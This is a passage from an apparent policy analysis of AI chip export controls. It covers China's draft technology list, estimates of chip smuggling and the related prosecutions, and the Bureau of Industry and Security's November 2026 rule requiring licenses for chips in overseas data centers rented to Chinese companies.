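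The Framework would not have prevented any of this, even if BIS had enforced it, because the laboratories needed only answers, not weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for abnormal use, share information with each other and subtly alter their answers to suspected accounts. Altered answers could harm customers whom the developer wrongly suspects. Developers also cannot easily stop laboratories from buying other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to block than direct access.

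### China's draft controls

Martindale also reports that in September 2026 China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called this routine and not aimed at any country. The timing suggests that the dispute with Washington played some part, but China had used the same list in 2020, when it added technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Chinese officials a say in any sale of TikTok.

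The list bans exports of prohibited technologies and requires companies to get a license to export restricted ones. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says that the prohibited category would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems. The draft also covers the design of AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon, side by side or stacked, which is one way Chinese companies can get more performance from older manufacturing equipment.

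AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Alibaba might therefore need a license to install a closed model in a Malaysian data center, but not to serve Malaysian customers from Hangzhou. BIS had made almost the same distinction in the Framework.

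The two governments differ more on open models. The Chinese controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. BIS had let developers publish weights without seeking approval. If the final Chinese rules require even a simplified license for a new open-weight model, officials in Beijing could delay or stop its release. Many countries without their own advanced models now rely on Chinese open-weight ones, so this would give China a new form of influence over them. Using that influence heavily would drive those countries back to American suppliers, which may be why the ministry stressed that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

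The list is a draft, but part of the system already applies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. A Chinese developer that wants to run its own model on chips in Malaysia may therefore have to deal with officials in Beijing about the model and in Washington about the chips.

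## Smuggling, diversion and enforcement, 2023 to 2026

Smugglers have brought large numbers of controlled chips into China, probably several hundred thousand by the end of 2025, even though chips are harder to move unnoticed than model weights. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so dealers advertise fairly openly, and researchers have used the advertisements to estimate the size of the trade.

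An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, described smuggling as happening only "to a limited extent". In *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large H100 operations were running by early 2024. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, so they had much less reason to smuggle. The Financial Times found a similar surge in 2025, when more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales.

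### How many chips reached China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers started from cases reported by six news outlets, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of its capacity for running models (1% to 30%).

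This method relies heavily on information from smugglers, who have reason to exaggerate when looking for customers. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and measures chips in H100-equivalents. Its median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers calculated the total in two ways:

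- They listed the known allegations of diversion, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted doubtful cases and scaled up the rest to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of 530,000.
- They multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000.

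The scaling in the first method depends on Epoch AI's guess that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they had noticed half, the first result would fall by about half. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nine tenths of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either. The second method borrows many of its assumptions from CNAS, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk made another estimate by extending CNAS's figures into 2025, so neither is independent of the CNAS study.

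By Epoch AI's figures, China's legal imports and domestic production of chips totaled roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The shares in the last two rows of this table are calculated from that total plus the smuggled chips.

| | Period | Central estimate | Range | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 1–40% of training capacity acquired that year; median 10% |
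| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | About 14–52%; central 27% |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About 19–57%; central 35% |

Customs records offer a check on smuggling that does not rely on smugglers' accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because exporters in Malaysia may have reason to hide the servers from customs and importers in China have little reason to. At about $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal around 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries often record the same trade differently and not every server contains AI chips.

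C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records, counted only what it could document: 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, so even these few chips matter for the military aim of the controls.

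The evidence supports a total of at least a few hundred thousand smuggled H100-equivalents. Whether the total is much higher depends on how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Buyers have paid one and a half to two times the normal price for smuggled chips, although Nvidia argues that such chips make poor data centers because it provides no service or support for them.

### The prosecutions

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, and Chang remained a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

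Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment gives specifics for only $510 million worth of these servers, which allegedly went to China in April and May 2025.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, to the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to divert servers, some of them for the Singaporean company Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers, and that one of these companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. Prosecutors also say the group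 showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left. Liaw is awaiting trial.

The other cases are much smaller. In October 2025 Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of these chips as having reached China. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in a case involving 400 A100s, and a California case involved about 1,600 chips. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand.

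By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Excluding the Super Micro case, the known amounts total a few hundred million dollars.

In February 2025, police in Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to American suppliers about who would use their servers. The case later grew to cover $390 million in transactions. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors there must show that a smuggler broke a local law, and one who deceived nobody in Singapore might not have done so. The court adjourned the case several times in 2025 while police looked for evidence abroad.

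### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed rents out AI chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg examined customs data and reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, containing at least 136,000 processors. More than half were Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest, according to Thairath Online. Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's customers, and renting the chips was legal as long as they stayed outside China.

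Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, some 50,000 fewer than customs records indicated. This gap is the main reason for suspecting diversion, but it is not proof, because the other chips could be in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody visited. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia said it found no evidence of diversion.

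American officials have confirmed the outline of their investigation. Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on 17 November, gives these dates:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
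- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The account of Commerce's dealings with Nvidia that summer is less certain, because it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times. They said that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the contact. The investigators declined to meet. Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

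The sequence of events in Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, does not show that the lawyer's intervention caused the halt. Prosecutors often ask another agency to hold off once they open a criminal case. Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively and that senior officials did not tell investigators to share information with Nvidia.

Megaspeed denies breaking any law. It told the Associated Press on 15 November that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate and that the chief executive whom agents interviewed had left in August 2025 (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is a defendant in the December indictment, although prosecutors now allege that other people diverted servers for Megaspeed. Epoch AI treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate, so the new charges mean it may have counted some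 chips twice.

The case became a political problem in November 2026. On the 4th, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to attend a closed briefing on the 18th. Huang resigned on the 12th, after news reports of a private relationship linked to Megaspeed raised security concerns. Nvidia's board reinstated him on the 23rd, saying it had heard from senior officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

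Members of Congress also asked why Commerce had not acted sooner against Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged the department's handling of restrictions on the company. In mid-November, more than two years after it began investigating, BIS had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. It may not have wanted to disturb a criminal case. Singapore's government complained that it asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and in April 2026 a data center company owned by Bain Capital removed it as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. Both companies acted before any public sanction.

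### What BIS can check

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS studied it in 2025, which paid for licensing and enforcement across every controlled product, from chips to aircraft parts. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported operations, while BIS spent about $55 million a year on enforcement. The White House asked for a 2026 BIS budget of $313 million, and Congress approved $235 million.

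BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In fiscal year 2023 the bureau completed about 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. It handled about 38,000 license applications that year, roughly 25 for each check. Officials checked a far smaller share of shipments, because most exports need no license. Chips going to Malaysia needed none until November 2026, so BIS often had no application to alert it to a large order.

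Sellers know more, but they do not always know the final buyer either. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through server makers and distributors. In late 2024 it asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. The May 2025 guidance on diversion left most of this checking to the sellers. CNAS proposed that BIS instead require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold on, which would show officials where to look.

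A person who deliberately breaks the controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million to $200 million, making a profit of $50 million to $100 million. The largest fine would be $200 million. If the chance of being caught is one in four, as Epoch AI assumes, the expected fine is $50 million, which is no more than the profit. BIS would also have trouble collecting the fine from a shell company in another country, and the threat of prison matters mainly to people whom the United States can arrest. Improving the chance of catching smugglers would therefore probably do more than raising fines.

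In their joint statement, the two departments said that penalties in export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they gave no amounts. They were presumably not comparing total fines, since BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times the Biden administration's total would be at least $5.4 billion. In any case, most large export fines have not involved AI chips.

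Paying informers might help find more cases, because employees can tell investigators things that shipping documents don't show, such as that a data center is empty. CNAS suggested a program like that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

### Verifying a chip's location

The replica servers in the Super Micro case show that officials can physically inspect and count machines without knowing whether they are the right ones. Some researchers and lawmakers want chips to have built-in location verification.

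One method is a more secure form of the ping test that BIS suggested in the Framework. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that should be in Johor. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took to arrive.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres from Singapore. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost twice as far away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

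An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than is physically possible. A computer in Johor cannot answer for a chip in Shenzhen because it does not have the chip's key. It would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the answer.

The method does not give an address, but officials mostly need to know that a chip is outside China. That is easy to establish in Johor but harder near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need to receive the chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is outside China, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.

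Nvidia has built software of this kind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated it privately and would offer it first for Blackwell chips. It uses security features already in the chips and measures the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers. Installation is optional, so the software can help honest data centers prove where their chips are, but smugglers will not install it.

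As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department six months to require location checks for controlled AI chips. Exporters would also have to report any sign that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. CNAS pointed out that BIS could do much of what the bill requires without Congress by making location checks a condition of export licenses.

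Nvidia has mainly objected to building control functions into chips. In August 2025 it published a statement that its products had no "kill switches" or back doors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit such features. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, because anyone who stole the controls could disable data centers around the world. The argument applies much less to a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number. The software could still contain flaws, but outside experts could inspect it if Nvidia published the code.

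Foreign buyers may still distrust automatic checks on chips. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals to track chips. A customer in Malaysia or India might also dislike reporting to servers run by an American company, and Huawei could use that concern to sell its own chips. But large buyers already accept inspections and customer checks, and an automatic signal is less intrusive than a visit from an American official.

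Smugglers could disconnect the chips or block the software, but then the replies would stop. BIS would know which chips had stopped replying and which company had bought them, and could refuse that company more chips until it explained why. With monthly checks on Megaspeed's 136,000 processors, investigators could have seen a large gap within weeks instead of piecing it together from customs records. Some chips would not reply because they were broken or their owners kept them offline for security, so officials would still need to follow up in person.

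The checks would do little about chips already in China, and older chips might never support them. The checks also would not reveal a Chinese customer who rents the chips remotely.

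## November 2026: the rule on renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies could rent them in a data center in Johor and send their work there over the internet. For years this was mostly legal. On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require a license for chips used this way on a large scale. The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and removed most of the AI Diffusion Framework from the regulations.

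### Why renting was legal

In its 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS had concluded that selling computing time over a network is not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes similar opinions on software. A company could let foreigners use a controlled program on its American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

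By late 2023, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy even one H100, and BIS would probably have denied the license. Under these opinions, however, Alibaba could rent 10,000 H100s from an unrelated Singaporean company without U.S. government approval. Renting chips is nearly as good as owning them for training a model. The May 2025 guidance restricted such training only if those involved knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

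Nobody has published a reliable total for the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced its rule. The largest known case is Megaspeed, which has imported at least 136,000 processors and has Alibaba among its customers. One forecast had ByteDance leasing 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the rate implied by Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia, that would power about 200,000 chips of Nvidia's 2025 generation. The real number is probably lower, because some of the capacity must go to ordinary servers.

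Investment figures are more reliable but less specific. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly $100 billion of data center investment in Malaysia since 2021, including projects for American companies. Rented chips in the region could plausibly number from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Renting may therefore have given Chinese developers about as much compute as smuggling did.

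### The Framework's long afterlife

When BIS stopped enforcing the Framework in May 2025, it promised a regulation to repeal it. Its published agenda that spring mentioned rescinding "portions" of the Framework and writing something "more streamlined". In late February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). This was apparently the draft that the Commerce Department withdrew two weeks later, and the Framework stayed in the regulations.

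BIS had announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Framework. On 12 May 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, decided that this policy was a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by a simple majority in each house, subject to the president's veto.

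The decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot make an agency enforce a regulation, most courts have read the Act as barring them from intervening, and President Trump would surely have vetoed a resolution to bring back the quotas. But the decision drew attention to exporters' awkward position. A company that shipped H100s to Warsaw without a license was ignoring a regulation that had not been repealed, and relying on a promise that BIS would not enforce it. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could in principle have sought one.

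A more serious problem concerned the subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which since November 2023 had needed licenses for advanced chips wherever they were located. The Framework had replaced the older country-by-country provisions with one worldwide license requirement. Once BIS said it would not enforce that requirement, exporters could argue that no enforceable rule remained, and that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest chips like any other local company.

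On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring reported. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. The article refers to an 18-month gap, but the guidance came less than 13 months after the May 2025 announcement. The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time, if any, is unknown. BIS's reading was the more natural one, since an agency that drops a new restriction does not usually mean to drop the old one too. Still, BIS took a year to state in writing the point that mattered most for China.

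### A rule written outside BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his links to Megaspeed's former chief executive. BIS was unusually open about who was responsible, attributing the text in its press release to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also ordered the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

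The Treasury and Commerce departments had been quarrelling in public. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. The day the rule came out, Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. He also said he understood both sides.

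Commerce used its powers under the 2018 Act to issue the 132-page rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies therefore had three days to comply after seeing the text.

### The license requirement for data centers

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will give companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The location of the data center makes no difference. In H100s, the threshold is

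12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so it takes 201, which fit into three of Nvidia's standard racks. The number of chips needed will keep falling as chips improve unless BIS raises the threshold.

This is a low limit for training. At 40% efficiency, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the Framework's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which total 32.4 million TPP, or 2.7 times the new limit, and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months, so BIS's limit still allows training a model of late-2024 standard, but hardly a leading model of 2026.

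BIS covered several ways a customer might try to stay under the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that compute is added together across "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose one operator rents a Chinese developer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Batam, Indonesia. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a license for further chips.

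A Chinese developer would gain little for training from renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected buildings, because the chips could not exchange results quickly enough. But it could run a separate copy of a finished model at each site, because each user's question can be answered independently. The limit therefore probably restricts training much more than it restricts serving customers, provided the developer can find enough unrelated companies to rent from.

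The requirement also applies when a data center's use changes after the chips arrive, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. It covers servers made abroad with a small share of American parts too, because BIS removed the usual allowance for low American content.

Read literally, the requirement covers chips that "will be used in a data center" that exceeds the limit, not just the rented chips. A Malaysian operator that rents 800 H100s to Alibaba would need a license for its next shipment even if all the new chips were for Malaysian banks. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Many may decide that a single Chinese customer is not worth keeping, which would extend the rule's effect well beyond the licenses BIS refuses.

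BIS will review the applications it does receive case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales, which still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy chips for a site outside China. Alibaba thus has a better chance of renting 5,000 Blackwell chips in Johor than of owning them there. The difference has some logic to it, because a company that rents out chips keeps them, can end the contract and cut off access, and has an interest in getting more chips.

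### Recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The obvious beneficiary is ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations and which is also one of China's leading developers of AI models.

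The exemption is the weakest part of the rule, because the same H100 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. The operator sees how much power the chips draw and how much data goes in and out, but a customer can encrypt the data, and many customers would object to closer inspection. An operator that rents ByteDance 20,000 chips for recommendations must either trust ByteDance's account of much of what they do or write a right of inspection into the contract. Without the exemption, however, BIS would have interfered with ordinary shopping and entertainment in dozens of countries and given customers a reason to prefer data centers with Chinese chips.

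### Existing contracts and disputed past deals

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license, until 17 February 2027. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". The wording is probably this limited because BIS controls only the movement of chips and changes in their use, and a chip that has done the same work for the same customer in Johor since 2024 involves neither. But BIS can refuse the operator its next generation of chips, which may be a sufficient threat to a company that has borrowed heavily to expand.

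Operators must decide before then whether to disclose what they have been doing. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says the existing license requirement covers chips exported "for entities headquartered in" the restricted countries. If "for" includes chips that a Malaysian company bought to serve Alibaba, some of these deals needed a license all along.

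Operators have a good answer, because BIS twice published opinions that supplying computing power was not an export, and in May 2025 it warned only about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. A company that read those documents would reasonably have concluded that other rentals were allowed. It is also hard to see why BIS needed a new section of the regulations if those rentals were already illegal. The answer is weaker where the operator was a front. A court might well find that a Chinese company was the real buyer if it chose the chips, paid for them in advance and controlled the machines, whatever the contract was called.

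The dispute affects operators even if nobody goes to court. To get a license, an operator has to describe its Chinese customers to the agency that may regard the earlier shipments as violations, so some will prefer to end the contracts quietly rather than apply.

### Licenses for five countries

The other main part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what BIS calls "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The first four countries are in Southeast Asia, close to where the smuggling cases took place. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious, though ByteDance announced plans in 2025 for a very large TikTok data center in the country's northeast.

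Exporters need no license under this part of the rule if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. They must report these shipments, every month according to Stan. The limit on renting still applies. Microsoft can therefore bring any number of chips into Johor without a license, unless the exporter knows that Microsoft will rent chips totaling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

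All five countries were in Tier 2 under the Framework. For Malaysia, the two systems compare as follows.

| | Framework, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company buying up to 1,699 H100s a year | No license | License |
| Malaysian company buying more | License, with approval presumed until the country reached about 50,000 H100s; up to 320,000 for each approved company by 2027 | License, with no national quota |
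| American cloud company | With universal status, up to 7% of its compute | No license and no limit, but monthly reports |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Approved operators could allow anything except training above 10^26 operations | License above 12 million TPP, except for recommendation systems |

Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the Framework. A Malaysian university that wants 100 H100s could have bought them by signing a certificate, but now it apparently has to wait for a license. Large Malaysian companies no longer face a fixed ceiling, but they have lost the published schedule of how many chips they could expect. American cloud companies gain the most, because the 7% limit is gone and their local competitors need permission for each order.

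The limit on renting is also stricter than the Framework's. In a year, 758 H100s running at 40% efficiency perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what the Framework would have let an approved operator provide to a Chinese customer for a single training run.

Perhaps the biggest change is in how the five countries are treated compared with others. Malaysia used to be in the same tier as Poland, India and Switzerland. Buyers in those three countries now need no license unless they are owned in a restricted country or plan to rent to Chinese companies. A list of five offends far fewer governments than the tiers did, but being on it is a more direct accusation.

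The new rule also affects chip designers in these countries. Since January 2025, contract manufacturers such as TSMC have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centers unless BIS recognises its designer or the manufacturer can show otherwise in one of several specified ways. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through front companies, as Huawei apparently had. The new rule leaves designers from places that need a license fewer ways to overcome this presumption, so a Singaporean start-up with an advanced chip for cars may find it harder to get the chip made.

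### What is left of the Framework

The rule repealed the worldwide license requirement, along with the tiers and quotas. It also removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. BIS restored the older license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Vietnam and the Gulf states.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two provisions: the license exception for companies that receive chips to manufacture or store them, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. The new rule could hardly work without that scope, since most of the chips it covers are made in Taiwan. The Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule to every country to ration chips, and the Trump administration now uses it to decide who may rent them.

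### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Malaysia has the most at stake. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and thinks that projects counting on Chinese demand are at risk. Lenders had grown nervous before the rule came out. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cites banking executives who said on 13 November that about half of all financing deals for planned data centers had stalled. The Megaspeed affair and the expectation of new controls must account for those stalled deals. Whether financing resumes now that the terms are known is a better test of the rule's cost.

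The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centers should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that his ministry would notify 117 approved data center projects once it officially received the requirements.

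Two weeks later Johari was less accommodating. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he told parliament his officials could not enforce the American rules without knowing who had imported the chips, and that he asked the United States for the names. The request is fair, because although Malaysia has required a permit for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, permit records would not identify smugglers, who do not apply. BIS will now collect many of the names through license applications and monthly reports. But the 2018 Act makes such information confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest, and Singapore's complaint about the help it received over Megaspeed suggests that the United States has been slow to share information.

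Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia accepted the rule for American companies but not limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Accepting the rule for American companies concedes little, because they are the ones that need no license to bring chips into the country. Malaysia also gains little by refusing limits on other investors. The license requirement applies to whoever sells or ships the chips, so Anwar cannot obtain them for a Chinese or Japanese investor by rejecting it. He can, however, withhold cooperation with inspections and investigations.

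BIS has anticipated this. In the rule, it threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system, and it threatens to add the companies involved to the Entity List. Import restrictions would be an unusual step for an export control agency, and a serious one for Malaysia, which sells large amounts of electronics to the United States. Governments unsure how much cooperation is enough may do more than the rule requires, or may conclude that American chips come with too many conditions.

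Singapore said only that it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). China's official account of the Shenzhen summit did not mention the rule.

### Why Congress may still legislate

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill, but the Senate had not passed it by the time BIS acted.

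The new rule does much of what Lawler wanted, but indirectly. BIS still regulates the export of chips, and takes into account what the exporter knows about later rentals. Wiley Rein observes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it. Because the rule still depends on exports, it does not, on its face, cover chips that never leave the United States. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, no chips are exported, and the rental is not an "in-country" transfer either, because the EAR uses that term for transfers within a foreign country. Lawler's bill would let BIS regulate the access itself, in Virginia as well as in Johor, including access to chips installed years ago.

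There is a case for leaving data centers in the United States out of the rule. If Chinese companies are going to rent chips somewhere, the government has the most control when they rent them in American data centers, because officials can inspect the sites, get a court order for their records and cut off a customer the same day. But that control doesn't reduce the compute the companies get, so people who want to deny China compute would want the same limit everywhere.

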